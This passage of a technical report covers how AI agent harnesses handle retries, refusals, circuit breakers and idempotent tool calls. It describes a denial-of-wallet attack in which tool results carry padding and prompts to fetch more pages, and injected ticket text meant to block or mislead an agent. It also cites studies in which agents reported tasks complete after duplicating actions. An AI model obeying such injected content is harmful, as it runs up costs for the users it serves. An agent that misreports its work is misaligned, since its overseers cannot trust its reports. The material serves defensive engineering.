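A circuit breaker can also be set to block only retries. Every request still gets one attempt, so users whom the failure doesn't affect keep their service. In *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers*, Brooker (2022) simulated this design with 100 clients and a service that failed at random. At high failure rates, the design added no load. However, the breakers began to open at about half the expected failure rate, because each client estimated the rate from only its own few calls.

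Brooker then divided the same traffic among 10, 100 and 1,000 clients. With more clients, the breakers opened too early and behaved almost like a rule against retries. Token buckets hardly limited retries, because each client started with a full bucket and made too few calls to empty it. This is a problem for agents that run in short-lived processes. If 1,000 runs each start with ten tokens, they can send 10,000 retries before their buckets are all empty.

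Breakers can also flap, or open and close repeatedly. Suppose a harness needs to make 100 calls a second to a damaged service that can handle only 40 and rejects the rest. With SmallRye's settings, the harness sends one trial call, which succeeds because the service is otherwise idle. The breaker closes, and the next 20 calls arrive in a fifth of a second. Eight succeed and 12 fail, so the breaker opens for another five seconds. In each 5.2-second cycle, the service completes nine calls, or fewer than two a second, although it could have completed 40.

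Requiring more successful trial calls wouldn't fix this, because they would keep succeeding while the load was low. Returning the traffic gradually would help more. Google recommends this when engineers add load to a group of servers, though mainly to let caches fill. Amazon's more general objection, in the Amazon Builders' Library, is that breakers give a system two distinct modes, which makes it hard to test, and can add considerably to recovery time. Amazon prefers token buckets for limiting retries.

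### Why a breaker misreads refusals

A breaker's effect depends on what the developer counts as a failure. Neither of the obvious choices works for refusals.

A circuit breaker that counts only HTTP errors and dropped connections records a refusal as a success, because the refusal arrives in a completed response. If a customer's log file triggers a refusal and the harness tries the call 200 times with the same result each time, the breaker records 200 successes and never opens, although the agent has made no progress.

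The breaker correctly treats the server as working, but it can't detect a blocked session. Refusals can also hide a real outage. With Fowler's counter, a refusal after four timeouts resets the count to zero. If this pattern repeats, 80% of calls time out and the breaker stays closed. A token bucket has a similar flaw if it counts refusals as successes, because those 200 refusals add enough tokens for 20 retries.

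Suppose the breaker counts every failure, including refusals, and is shared by fifty healthy sessions and one blocked session. Each healthy session makes one call every ten seconds, so together they make five calls a second. The blocked session retries immediately after each refusal and makes ten calls a second. Two thirds of all calls now fail, or about 13 of the last 20, so the breaker opens and cuts off all 50 healthy sessions, although the model was working normally for them.

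After five seconds, the breaker lets one call through. If the mix of calls is still the same, this call has a two-in-three chance of coming from the blocked session and failing. On average it takes three trial calls, or 15 seconds, before one succeeds and the breaker closes. The next 20 calls take 1.3 seconds and usually open it again. The healthy sessions can therefore reach a healthy model only about 8% of the time.

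The damage depends on how often the blocked session retries. If it made one call every ten seconds, like the other sessions, only 2% of calls would fail and the breaker would stay closed. But even at that rate, if the blocked session is the only one active at night, it can fill the breaker's window with refusals, and the breaker will be open when the next customer arrives.

Fowler warned that some errors should not trip a circuit breaker and suggested different thresholds for different kinds of error. A harness that follows this advice has to classify each failure before the breaker counts it.

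### Amazon's guidance for agents

AWS's *AGENTREL07-BP02 Enable automatic recovery from agent execution failures* tells agent developers to classify failures as they occur. Calls that fail because of rate limits, temporary unavailability or passing infrastructure errors are worth retrying. Authentication errors, invalid inputs and denied permissions don't justify a retry, because the same call will fail again.

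For failures worth retrying, AWS recommends exponential backoff with full jitter, with fewer retries and longer waits for rate limits than for other transient errors. It then sets retry budgets at two levels:

- **Per run.** One limit caps the retries within a single agent run, which stops a runaway loop.
- **Across runs.** A shared counter in a fast database adds up the retries of all concurrent runs. When the shared budget is used up, the system rejects further retries.

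AWS warns that limiting retries in each run may not protect the whole system. If 1,000 runs can each retry five times, they can send 5,000 retries in an outage. A shared counter could cap the total at 200, however many runs there are. AWS calls this counter a circuit breaker, but this report calls it a retry budget because it blocks only retries, not first attempts.

A shared counter also addresses the problem Brooker found with many small clients, because it doesn't rely on data from a single client. Brooker cautioned that sharing state makes a system considerably more complex. The harness depends on the database that holds the counter, and its developers have to decide how to handle retries when that database fails.

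AWS's guidance doesn't include refusals in either of its lists. Refusals resemble its non-retryable failures, but AWS also recommends automatic prompt refinement when a model's output fails validation. A developer who treated a refusal as invalid output could build a harness that keeps rewording the refused request. The per-run budget would limit the number of attempts, but the harness would still be handling the refusal wrongly.

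### Do real agents have limits?

Many agent frameworks provide a limit on turns or steps, but developers can leave it out, disable it or put it in the wrong place. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, built a tool called IAL-SCAN to find loops that lack an effective limit. IAL stands for "infinite agentic loop". The tool reads an agent's source code without running it, in four steps:

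1. It identifies model calls, tool calls, loops, retries and limits in the code, including those that a framework creates behind the scenes.
2. It connects them in a graph that shows which step can lead to which.
3. It looks for cycles in the graph that can repeatedly make costly calls or add to the agent's stored state.
4. It checks whether a limit covers each cycle, and reports those without one.

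The third and fourth steps matter because agents normally run in loops, and a limit somewhere in the program may not stop a particular loop. Suppose an agent can take up to ten turns to write an answer, and a second program checks the answer and restarts the agent if it is inadequate. The ten-turn limit applies to each attempt, but nothing limits the number of attempts, so IAL-SCAN would report the outer loop. It also doesn't count an exit that depends on the model's output as a limit, because a loop that ends only when the model stops calling tools might never end.

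Hou and colleagues ran the tool on 6,549 public Python projects built with eight agent frameworks. It flagged 340 possible unbounded loops, and a language model filtered out those that looked harmless, leaving 74. Two of the researchers reviewed each one and confirmed 68 unbounded loops in 47 projects. The other six had limits that the tool had missed, such as a framework's default of three iterations.

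Unbounded retries were the most common pattern, accounting for 17 of the 68 loops. LiteRAG asks a model for a plan until it can parse the answer, ignoring parsing errors and setting no limit on attempts. Another confirmed loop was in a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA. When the model returns an empty answer, the program adds the message "Respond with a real output" to the history and calls the model again. A refusal with no text could keep that loop going, with a longer context each time. The researchers judged that 19 of the 68 loops could fill the model's context window.

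The 47 projects are 0.7% of those scanned, but that figure is not an estimate of how many agents lack adequate limits. IAL-SCAN missed seven loops that Hou and colleagues found when they compared its results with those of two general methods based on language models. The tool checks only whether a limit covers a loop, not whether the limit is sensible or shared across runs. The researchers confirmed the loops by reading the code, so the study doesn't measure how often the loops run out of control.

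The tool also deliberately excludes loops whose lack of progress isn't visible in the code. For example, an agent with a limit of 500 turns might search for the same missing file 400 times. Static analysis finds nothing wrong because the code has an effective limit. Whether each turn makes progress depends on what the model writes and what the tools return, so only a check during the run can detect this kind of loop. The same applies to an agent that keeps getting the same refusal but stays within its limit.

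Even a framework with sensible defaults may lack the shared retry budget that AWS recommends. Strands limits the number of attempts and by default retries only throttling errors, which a provider returns when it limits a client's request rate. But its documentation warns developers not to share a retry object between agents, so a thousand agents have a thousand separate limits unless the developer adds a shared one.

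### What can an unbounded loop cost?

In a denial-of-wallet attack, someone runs up the victim's bill by exploiting the replay of the conversation history. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who control the results of a tool the agent already uses. The tool might return a plausible document with a lot of padding and a suggestion to fetch the next page. When the agent fetches it, the harness resends all the earlier pages, and the victim pays to process them again.

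If the first prompt has P tokens and each tool result adds T, then N calls process this many input tokens in total:

N × P + N(N − 1)/2 × T

If the first prompt has 5,000 tokens and each call adds a 10,000-token result to the next prompt, 50 calls process 12.5 million tokens. At Claude Opus 5.5's uncached price of $4 per million tokens, that costs $50. Doubling the calls to 100 raises the cost to $200. Prompt caching would lower both amounts.

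Zhang and colleagues ran 243 sessions with models from six families. In the most extreme session, the total input was 14,293 times the size of the first call. That ratio overstates the increase in cost, since the first call can be very small and any long session repeats its history. The most expensive attack cost $3.40 at list prices, about 136 times the $0.025 that a normal session cost at most. These were deliberate attacks, so their costs aren't evidence of what a typical accidental loop costs, but an accidental loop that keeps adding to the history grows in the same way.

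Neither an ordinary breaker nor a retry budget would stop such an attack, because every call can succeed. A harness needs other limits. Zhang and colleagues tested limits on prompt size, context growth, repeated calls and total spending, which the harness checks before it sends a tool result back to the model. Together, these limits stopped all 41 recorded attacks that the researchers replayed. Deleting old tool results worked poorly when agents needed them later. In tests with two providers, agents completed only 2 of 12 such tasks after deletion, compared with 10 and 11 when the harness compressed the results instead.

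The researchers also audited 95 public projects that implement the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. Only 17 enforced any of the four kinds of limit, and just one limited cost. These projects contain tool servers and the software that carries their messages, but Zhang and colleagues argue that the limits belong in the harness. The audit doesn't show how many harnesses cap their spending.

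## How can a harness tell a refusal from a transient error?

A refusal often reaches the harness as a successful response, whereas a transient error usually arrives as an error. Model calls typically travel over HTTP, which uses status code 200 for success, codes in the 400s for problems with the request and codes in the 500s for problems at the server. A harness that checks only these codes will retry some requests that can't succeed and accept some refusals as answers. To avoid both mistakes, a harness also has to read certain fields in the response, and sometimes the model's text.

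### Three forms of refusal at Anthropic

Anthropic documents three forms of refusal for its API:

- **Classifier refusal.** The response has status 200 and the stop reason "refusal".
- **Failed input check.** The API returns a 400 error because the input failed validation or a copyright check.
- **Model refusal.** The response looks like any other finished answer.

Suppose the customer's log file in the support case sets off the classifier for cyber harm. A shortened version of the response might look like this:

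```json
{
  "stop_reason": "refusal",
  "stop_details": {
    "category": "cyber",
    "explanation": "(a sentence for people to read)"
  },
  "content": []
}
```

The content is empty because the classifier stopped the request before the model wrote anything. The "stop_details" object appears only with refusals, and its category is the policy area that the classifier detected. Anthropic lists five:

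| Category | What the request might do |
|---|---|
| "cyber" | Enable cyber harm, such as writing malware |
| "bio" | Enable biological harm |
| "frontier_llm" | Help to develop competing AI models |
| "reasoning_extraction" | Make the model write out its internal reasoning |
| "general_harms" | Break another part of the usage policy |

The category and explanation are both null when a refusal fits none of these areas. The null is permanent, so waiting for a category won't help. A harness should recognise a refusal by the stop reason alone, because also requiring a category would miss these cases. It should treat an unfamiliar category like a null one, because the list can change; an Anthropic guide to fallback for Claude Fable 5 has only three categories.

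The same guide also contradicts the three forms above by describing the model's own refusals as having the stop reason "refusal", like classifier refusals. A harness should therefore check for a model refusal both in the stop reason and in the form described above.

A "reasoning_extraction" refusal often suggests a problem in the developer's own prompt. A harness might ask the model to fill in a "reasoning" field with each tool call, perhaps so that engineers can check its decisions later. Anthropic warns that such wording, which may be in a system prompt or a tool description, can trigger the classifier. The harness sends both with every request, so it could get refusals on unrelated tickets until the developer changes the prompt.

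### How other providers report refusals

When a developer asks an OpenAI model for structured output (an answer in a fixed data format) and the model declines for safety reasons, the response includes a "refusal" field with the model's explanation. If a content filter interrupts the answer instead, the finish reason, OpenAI's equivalent of a stop reason, is "content_filter".

OpenAI's Responses API marks an interrupted answer as "incomplete". OpenAI lists both "content_filter" and "max_output_tokens" as possible reasons. A harness that checks only for "incomplete" might treat the answer as too long and ask the model to continue, even when a filter stopped it.

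Google's APIs report blocked content in two ways. Google's *Safety settings* says the Interactions API returns a 400 error for both blocked input and blocked output. On Google's cloud platform for businesses, the harness gets a response object. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, this object contains a "blockReason" if the prompt was blocked, or a finish reason such as "SAFETY" if the answer was blocked, with the answer's text removed. A reply in a Google developer forum thread, *FinishReason*, says the earlier Gemini API returns status code 200 for blocked requests. A team that moves its agent from that API to the Interactions API may therefore see its error rate jump even if the number of refusals stays the same.

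According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, Azure, which also hosts OpenAI's models, returns a 400 error when it filters a prompt and status 200 when it filters an answer.

| API | Blocked input | Blocked output |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Messages API | 200, stop reason "refusal" | The same, possibly after some text |
| OpenAI Responses API | For some cybersecurity requests, error code "cyber_policy" | "incomplete", with the reason "content_filter" |
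| Google Interactions API | 400, with a code such as "safety" or "jailbreak" | 400, with a code such as "safety" |
| Google's cloud platform | "blockReason", and no answer | Finish reason such as "SAFETY", and no text |
| Azure OpenAI | 400, code "content_filter" | 200, finish reason "content_filter" |

According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the "cyber_policy" code can mean either that a classifier flagged one request or that OpenAI has temporarily revoked access for a user or the whole organisation. Other requests will still work in the first case, but in the second they will all fail until access returns. The code is the same in both cases, so the harness has to check whether unrelated requests are also failing.

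If Azure's filter is down or too slow, the request still completes with status 200 and an unfiltered answer, and the only sign is an error message in the "content_filter_results" field. A retry of a blocked request might therefore succeed only because the filter was down.

### What each signal suggests

This table combines the providers' signals with the chance that an identical request would succeed.

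| Signal | Likely cause | Could an identical request succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| 503, 529 or a dropped connection | Overload or network fault | Yes, after a wait |
| 429 with a "retry-after" header | Rate limit | Yes, after the stated wait |
| 429 for a used-up quota or spending cap | Account limit | Not until the limit resets or someone raises it |
| 500 or 504 | Server fault, or a context that is too long | Yes for a fault, rarely for a long context |
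| 400 with a safety code | Blocked input or output | Unlikely for input, possible for output |
| Other 400 errors | Malformed request or failed input check | No |
| Stop reason "refusal" | Safety classifier | Unlikely |
| "end_turn" with no content | The model treats its turn as complete | Unlikely |
| "end_turn" with text that declines | Model refusal | Possibly |
| "max_tokens" with an unfinished tool call | Output limit too low | Unlikely |
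| "malformed_function_call" | The model wrote an invalid tool call | Possibly |
| "model_context_window_exceeded" | No room left in the context | Unlikely |

"Possibly" applies where the outcome depends on the model's wording. A model often writes something different on a second attempt, so it may produce a valid tool call or avoid a sentence that an output filter would block. Retrying doesn't change the text that an input filter receives.

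Google's *Troubleshooting guide* recommends retrying 408, 429 and 5xx errors but not 400 or 403. This rule fits most of the table but is too simple for 429 and 500 errors. At Anthropic, a 429 can mean that an organisation has reached its monthly spending cap. Anthropic notes that this kind of 429 has no "retry-after" header and continues until access is restored. Google's Interactions API uses the error text "rate_limit_exceeded" for a limit per minute or second and "quota_exceeded" for a daily limit. A harness that reads only the 429 code would apply the same short waits to both.

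### Cases that mislead a harness

**Refusals in a stream.** Providers can send an answer in pieces as the model writes it. The status code arrives at the start, so the answer can still fail after a 200, as Anthropic warns. Anthropic explains that the stop reason in its streams is null at first and arrives in an event near the end. Suppose a reply to the customer stops halfway. If the last event contains the stop reason "refusal", a classifier intervened. If an error event arrived, the server failed partway. If neither arrived, the connection probably dropped.

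With other providers, a harness needs to check error events more closely because they can report refusals. OpenAI's "cyber_policy" error can arrive mid-stream, and Google's Interactions API reports a safety block as an error event. In all these cases the harness has part of an answer, and whether it can safely resend the request depends on what it has already done with that part. Anthropic says to discard the partial answer after a refusal.

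OpenAI may hold back a stream while it runs additional safety checks. If a check fails, the request stops before any text appears. A harness with a short timeout could mistake the delay for an overloaded server and resend the request, which might start another check. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* adds that a check doesn't by itself mean the user broke a rule.

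A refusal can look like completed work. When developers submit many requests as a batch and collect the results later, Anthropic marks a refused item as "succeeded" because the API processed it without an error. If a company summarises 5,000 old tickets this way and counts only items marked "errored", it may find no failures and still lack some of the summaries. The same can happen in Managed Agents, a product in which Anthropic runs the agent loop. Anthropic says that a refused turn ends and the session goes idle, so the agent can appear to have finished its task.

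**Empty replies.** Claude sometimes returns two or three tokens with no content and the stop reason "end_turn". The refusal shown above also has empty content, but here the cause is usually the structure of the message history. For example, if the harness always adds a line of text after a tool result, the model may learn to end its turn there. Resending the same history rarely helps. Anthropic recommends removing the extra text and, as a last resort, adding a new message that asks the model to continue. Without a limit on these messages, the harness could enter a loop like the one in NVIDIA's virtual assistant.

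If the model reaches the output limit while writing a tool call, the harness gets a truncated call that it can't parse. A harness that tries to parse the call before reading the stop reason will report invalid output and may ask the model to correct its formatting, even though the real problem is that the limit was too low. Anthropic recommends resending the request with a higher limit. Google's "malformed_function_call" is a different error, which Google's *Vertex AI V1 API* attributes to an invalid call from the model.

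**A context that is too long** can look like a transient error. Claude stops with "model_context_window_exceeded" when an answer fills the remaining space. The Gemini API's errors can be much less helpful. Google lists an overlong context as an example cause of a 500 error, and a prompt too large to process in time as an example cause of a 504. Both codes normally suggest a server fault, and Google's Python SDK retries such errors up to four times. An agent with an overlong history could therefore send the same huge request five times, waiting between attempts, and then report that the service was down.

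A harness can often tell whether the context or the server is causing a repeated 500 error by comparing sessions. If short sessions succeed and one very long session keeps getting a 500, the context is the more likely cause. If short sessions fail too, the server probably has a fault.

A company that uses a provider's model may also screen requests with its own rules, which can produce signals similar to the provider's. On Google's cloud platform, the finish reason "MODEL_ARMOR" means that Model Armor, a screening service that customers configure, blocked the answer. On Azure, a company's own list of forbidden terms can cause the same "content_filter" error as Microsoft's filters, and only the details inside the error distinguish them. The harness should check those details before it considers a fallback.

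### Why error rates miss refusals

Monitoring systems often track the share of requests that end in an error. Suppose the support agent makes 10,000 calls a day. Of these, 50 fail because of overload and 300 return classifier refusals with status 200. The monitor shows an error rate of 0.5%, although 3.5% of the calls produce no usable answer.

The error rate is even harder to interpret with several providers. The same 300 refusals would all appear as errors in Google's Interactions API, but on Azure only those caused by the prompt would. A company that moves traffic between these services could see its error rate change while its customers get the same number of answers.

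A harness can avoid confusing refusals with transient errors by giving every response a label from the harness's own set before counting anything. The labels might be "transient error", "classifier refusal", "model refusal", "truncated answer" and "invalid request". The harness can then record each refusal with its provider, model, category and session.

The harness should count both refusals and sessions with at least one refusal, because the same total can have very different causes. If 290 of the 300 refusals came from one session, a single ticket is probably blocked and the harness is repeating the call. If they came from 290 sessions, a more likely cause is a new system prompt or a change in the provider's classifier.

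Anthropic recommends recording one event for each refusal and one for each answer from a fallback model, then alerting on the difference between the two counts. But if two models refuse a request and a third answers it, the difference grows by one even though the customer got a reply. Counting the requests that ended without an answer is more direct and avoids this error.

Refusals can also raise the error rate. Anthropic counts refused requests against the customer's rate limit, even when it doesn't bill for them. If a blocked session repeats its call often enough, the API will start to return 429 errors to healthy sessions. The monitor then shows a rate-limit problem, and an engineer who looks only at errors might ask for a higher limit.

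### How can a harness detect model refusals?

When a model declines in ordinary text, most APIs provide no field that marks the refusal. Google's image generation guide describes such a refusal as a text response with the finish reason "STOP", the same as for a successful answer. This is worse in an agent, because a response without a tool call normally ends the loop. If an agent working on a customer's ticket writes that it can't analyse an attacker's code, the harness may record the ticket as finished and send that sentence to the customer.

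String matching takes less compute than any other way to look for these refusals. The harness searches each answer for phrases such as "I can't help with" or "I'm unable to", which takes almost no time and always gives the same result for the same text. But many refusals use other words. The model might write "Let's focus on securing the account instead", answer half of the question, or decline in Polish. In customer support, ordinary answers also contain the phrases the harness looks for, as in "I'm sorry, but we can't refund orders after 30 days".

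A judge model can handle more of these cases. The harness sends it the task and the answer, and the judge classifies whether the answer declines the task. It can detect a refusal in unfamiliar words and distinguish a refund policy from a refusal to work. However, every answer then needs an extra call, which can fail for all the reasons described above. If the answer quotes the attacker's code, the judge's own safety classifier may block the call. Injected content in the answer might also cause a wrong judgement. The harness should record a failed judgement as "unknown", because recording it as "no refusal" would hide any refusal in that answer.

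The choice depends on how common refusals are and what each mistake costs. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers a day are model refusals. These illustrative rates show how the two methods might compare:

| | String matching | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of refusals detected | 60% | 95% |
| Share of normal answers wrongly flagged | 3% | 0.5% |
| Refusals missed per day | 40 | 5 |
| False alarms per day | 297 | About 50 |

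String matching flags only 3% of normal answers as refusals, but five out of six of its alarms are false because normal answers are much more common than refusals. If the harness misses a refusal, it might leave a customer without help or mark unfinished work as done. After a false alarm, it discards a good answer and pays for another one, or passes the ticket to a person unnecessarily.

If a missed refusal costs $5 and a false alarm costs $1, string matching's mistakes cost $497 a day and the judge's about $75. The judge is then worth using if each call costs less than about four cents. With different rates, string matching could be the better choice, so a developer should first label a sample of the agent's real answers by hand and measure both methods on it.

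A harness can also make refusals easier to detect by asking for structured output with a field such as "outcome", which the model sets to "completed" or "declined". OpenAI similarly advises developers to tell the model what to return when the input can't lead to a valid result, since the model may otherwise invent values to fit the format. With an outcome field, the harness doesn't have to infer a refusal from the wording, but it still depends on the model to fill in the field correctly.

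### What the signals can't show

Even a clear classifier refusal doesn't reveal which text caused it, or why. Suppose the support agent gets a refusal with the category "cyber". The customer may have asked for help writing malware. The classifier may have mistaken the customer's log of a real break-in for an attack. Or an attacker may have put suspicious text in the ticket to stop the agent from reading it. The harness could receive the same response in all three cases.

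A refusal's category gives some indication of how likely it is to be a false positive. Anthropic charges for refusals that arrive before any output only in categories where it measures few false positives, and "cyber" and "general_harms" are not among them. This suggests that false positives are more of a concern in those two categories, but it doesn't show whether the refusal of a particular ticket was one.

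Azure comes closest to identifying injected content. Its filter has a separate category for instructions injected through documents, which Microsoft calls indirect attacks, but to use it the developer has to mark which parts of the prompt are documents. The flag is a classifier's estimate, so a security manual that quotes an attack could also trigger it. Google's "jailbreak" code is less specific because it applies to the whole input, which may contain both the user's words and text from a tool.

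Developers may be unable to tell from an error what triggered a content filter, as two forum posts show. In *Avoiding jailbreak flag at a Generation flag in RAG*, a program that adds retrieved documents to its prompts was still getting Azure's "content_filter" error on its fifth attempt. The question was harmless, asking in Polish about credit risk at banks, and the error didn't show whether the question or a retrieved passage had caused it. In *Responses API with Deep Research with MCP Tool*, a research agent stopped with the reason "content filter" after fetching files that its developer considered harmless. The developer asked how to find out what had triggered the filter, since the API's response didn't include that information.

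A harness could remove one item at a time and resend the request until it succeeds. That may identify the log file as the trigger, but a person would still have to decide whether the file is an attack or evidence of one. The test is also risky because OpenAI can suspend access after repeated suspicious requests. If the company running the harness doesn't send a separate identifier for each end user, the suspension may apply to the whole organisation.

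## When is it safe to send the same request again?

A retry suits a transient error, but the failed request may already have had an effect. If an overloaded provider rejects a call, the harness can safely resend it because nothing has happened. But if the connection drops halfway through an answer, the model may already have requested a refund and the harness may already have issued it, so resending could issue a second one.

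### How far did the response get?

Anthropic's error guide for Claude Code describes a retry policy based on this distinction. Claude Code allows its usual ten retries if nothing has arrived, fewer once the model has finished its reasoning, and none once the model has completed a block of text or a tool call. The table shows one response from start to finish.

| When the failure arrives | What Claude Code does |
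|---|---|
| While it sets up a secure connection | Stops at once if the certificate is invalid, but retries a temporary fault such as a handshake timeout |
| Before any of the response | Retries overloads, server errors and timeouts up to ten times, but a stalled stream only once |
| After the response has begun, with no part complete | Resends after a dropped connection, even if some text has appeared |
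| After the reasoning, before any text or tool call | Retries a server error or dropped connection up to twice, and a stalled stream once |
| After a complete block of text or tool call, or once one has begun after the reasoning | Doesn't resend; keeps the complete parts, runs any complete tool calls and continues from their results |
| After the whole response | Keeps the response and ends the turn normally |

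The rule in the fifth row prevents duplicate actions. Suppose the model completes a call that refunds a customer and is starting a second call when the connection drops. The history doesn't yet contain the refund, so if the harness resent the request, the model would probably generate the refund call again. Claude Code instead runs the completed call, adds the result to the history and calls the model again.

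If the interrupted response contains only text, the user may see an incomplete answer with a notice. When no one is at the keyboard, Claude Code first prompts the model to continue where it stopped, up to three times in a row.

Several version changes corrected earlier mistakes:

- **Certificates.** Before version 2.1.199, Claude Code used up all its retries on invalid certificates, although waiting can't repair a certificate. Anthropic's release notes describe these errors as "burning retries" before the user saw any useful advice.
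- **Partial output.** Before the same version, a server error in the middle of a response made Claude Code discard the partial output and report the whole turn as an error.
- **Failed key scripts.** Some companies use a script to supply the API key. Before version 2.1.208, if the script failed, Claude Code kept sending a placeholder key until its retries ran out. It now gives up within three attempts.
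- **Oversized requests.** Before version 2.1.218, Claude Code could keep resending a request that still didn't fit after it had reserved less space for the answer. It now compacts the history when it can't reduce the request any further.
- **Errors after reasoning.** Before version 2.1.284, a server error between the reasoning and the answer ended the turn. Claude Code now retries up to twice, since the model hasn't yet asked for any action.

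Three of these changes removed retries that could never have worked, while the last one added retries that were safe.

### When a payment succeeds but the reply is lost

Claude Code's policy covers calls to the model, but the tools the model uses can fail in a similar way. Suppose an agent pays a supplier's invoice for $500. The payment service makes the payment, but the connection drops before its reply arrives, so the harness's request times out. The request would also time out if it had never reached the service or if the service were still processing it.

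Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) call this a non-atomic failure in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*. A tool call is atomic if its response accurately reports what changed. Besides lost replies, the paper covers changes that aren't visible yet, actions that only partly take effect, and conflicts with another process that has changed the same data.

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, describe three ways to go wrong when the outcome is unknown:

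- **Pay again.** If the first payment went through, the supplier gets $1,000.
- **Assume success.** If the first payment failed, the invoice remains unpaid.
- **Request a refund.** If the first payment failed, the agent reverses a payment that never happened.

A harness can make the first mistake without the model's knowledge. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models in 25,930 runs on simulated services such as billing, email and software deployment. In one comparison, a layer beneath the model automatically retried timeouts and server errors up to three times, as many client libraries do. The share of runs in which every required action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

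Duplicates are also easy to miss. In Li's main experiment, agents reported the task as complete in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated an action.

### Idempotency keys

An idempotent action has the same effect whether it happens once or several times. Setting a ticket's status to "closed" is idempotent, but sending a payment isn't. An idempotency key makes a payment request safe to repeat. The client attaches the same unique key to the first request and every retry, and the service uses it to recognise repeats.

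*Idempotent requests* explains how this works at Stripe, a payments company. In version 1 of its API, Stripe saves the response to the first request if it has begun to carry out that request. A second request with the same key gets the saved response and doesn't cause a second payment. If the second request has the same key but different parameters, such as another amount, Stripe returns an error.

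The protection has a time limit because Stripe may delete a key after 24 hours and would then treat a repeat as a new request. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* therefore tells developers to stop retrying after 24 hours and find out what happened, for instance by looking up the payment.

A retry with the same key can also be safe but useless. Stripe saves 500 errors too, so a harness that keeps retrying after one may get the same error each time, even if the payment went through. A new key would avoid the saved error but could cause a second payment. After a rate limit error, the harness can wait and resend the request with the same key, because Stripe rejects rate-limited requests before carrying them out and saves nothing.

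*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) turns this into a rule. A retry is justified if the service guarantees that the original key will prevent a second effect. Otherwise, the agent needs proof that the first attempt has ended without an effect and can't take effect later. A search that finds no payment isn't enough, because three situations could produce that result. The table shows how many payments each choice leads to.

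| What the agent does | First attempt failed | First attempt still running | Payment made but not yet visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resends with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Resends with a new key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Doesn't resend | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the original key gives one payment in all three cases.

### Checking before repeating an action

Many services don't accept idempotency keys. The harness can then check whether the action has already happened. Mansoor and colleagues built a wrapper that combines this check with keys where the service supports them:

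1. It sends the request with a key.
2. If the response is a clear success or a definite failure, it returns that result.
3. If the outcome is unclear, it waits and checks the state of the service.
4. If the action has happened, it reports success. If not, it resends the request with the same key. If the check is inconclusive, it waits and checks again.

The check has to cover the whole result. For an invoice, the wrapper looks for a row with the right invoice number and amount, because an interrupted call may have created an incomplete row.

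The researchers tested the wrapper in a simulator with Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. One task was to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message. The other was to record an invoice. The simulator injected faults at three levels. At the low level, 5% of calls timed out after the request had gone out, rising to 20% at the medium and 35% at the high. The other kinds of fault also became more common at each level.

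For comparison, the researchers told a second agent to retry failed calls without checking and to omit keys. They ran each combination of task, fault level and method 25 times, for a total of 300 runs.

| Task and fault level | Runs with duplicates, plain retry | Runs with duplicates, wrapper | Success, plain retry | Success, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 20% | 0% | 92% | 100% |
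| Customer, medium | 44% | 16% | 84% | 100% |
| Customer, high | 72% | 20% | 64% | 100% |
| Invoice, low | 32% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Invoice, medium | 52% | 16% | 96% | 96% |
| Invoice, high | 76% | 20% | 96% | 100% |

The wrapper reduced duplicates in every setting. Four of the six reductions are significant at the 5% level, although the paper's summary calls all six significant. The comparison also favours the wrapper, because the other agent was told not to check.

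A separate test on the customer task suggests that the check matters more than the retry. Plain retries led to duplicates in about 42% of runs, and the full wrapper led to them in 28%. A version that checked but never retried, and so had fewer chances to go wrong, led to duplicates in only 20%. It also completed 80% of tasks, compared with 72% for the full wrapper.

Checking whether the first request took effect before sending it again works well when that request has already finished. In Li's tests, the six strongest models usually checked first, so they duplicated an action in only 0.5% of runs when the service had carried it out but the reply was lost. They duplicated the action in 56% of runs when the first request was still in progress.

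Li proves that no amount of checking can fully solve this problem unless the agent knows how long a request can stay in progress. Suppose an agent resends a payment if it finds no sign of the first one after five minutes. This is right if the first request was lost. But if the service carries out the first request after six minutes, the agent sees the same thing during the first five, so it resends the payment and the supplier gets paid twice. The same can happen with a longer wait, because the service might take longer still.

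If the maximum delay is short and known, waiting is enough. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a harness that waited two minutes before checking got every action right in 99% of runs. With delays between 40 seconds and two hours, a harness that waited an hour got every action right in only 84% of runs, and the average run took about 50 minutes. When every service accepted keys and the harness attached them, 94% of runs were fully correct and the average run took a minute and a half.

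A check can even do harm if its result is out of date. In Li's tests, the strongest models duplicated 28% to 31% of the non-idempotent actions they could check, but only 13% of those they couldn't. When they couldn't check, they usually asked a human operator.

### What should the key be built from?

When a harness retries a tool call by itself, it can resend the stored request with the stored key. The problem starts when the model writes the action again, for example after a reset has removed the first call from its context.

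Mansoor and colleagues calculate their key from the agent's ID, the type of action, the content of the request and a time interval. If the model first writes "Invoice 311, March" as the payment note and later writes "March invoice (311)", the key changes. The time interval can also change the key if the harness recalculates it for a repeat. With one-minute intervals, a request at 12:00:58 and a repeat at 12:01:02 would then get different keys.

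A key that the model makes up is no more reliable. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an agent transfer money through a simulated bank that recognised repeats by their reference number. A crash after the transfer returned the agent to an earlier checkpoint, and it sent the money again with a new reference number. All ten trials ended in a duplicate transfer, compared with none of the ten trials without the checkpoint.

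A model can also choose the wrong key when it has the right one. In *RetryBench*, the prompt mentioned an extra, invalid key. GPT-5.6 Luna used the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the invalid one an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models always used the valid key.

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, measured how well keys based on content would work. They examined recorded runs in which agents wrote code to operate simulated apps and the code failed partway through. In 143 cases, they could confirm that some changes had taken effect and judge what the agent did next. The agent's recovery did harm in 30 of these cases, 20 of which involved duplicates.

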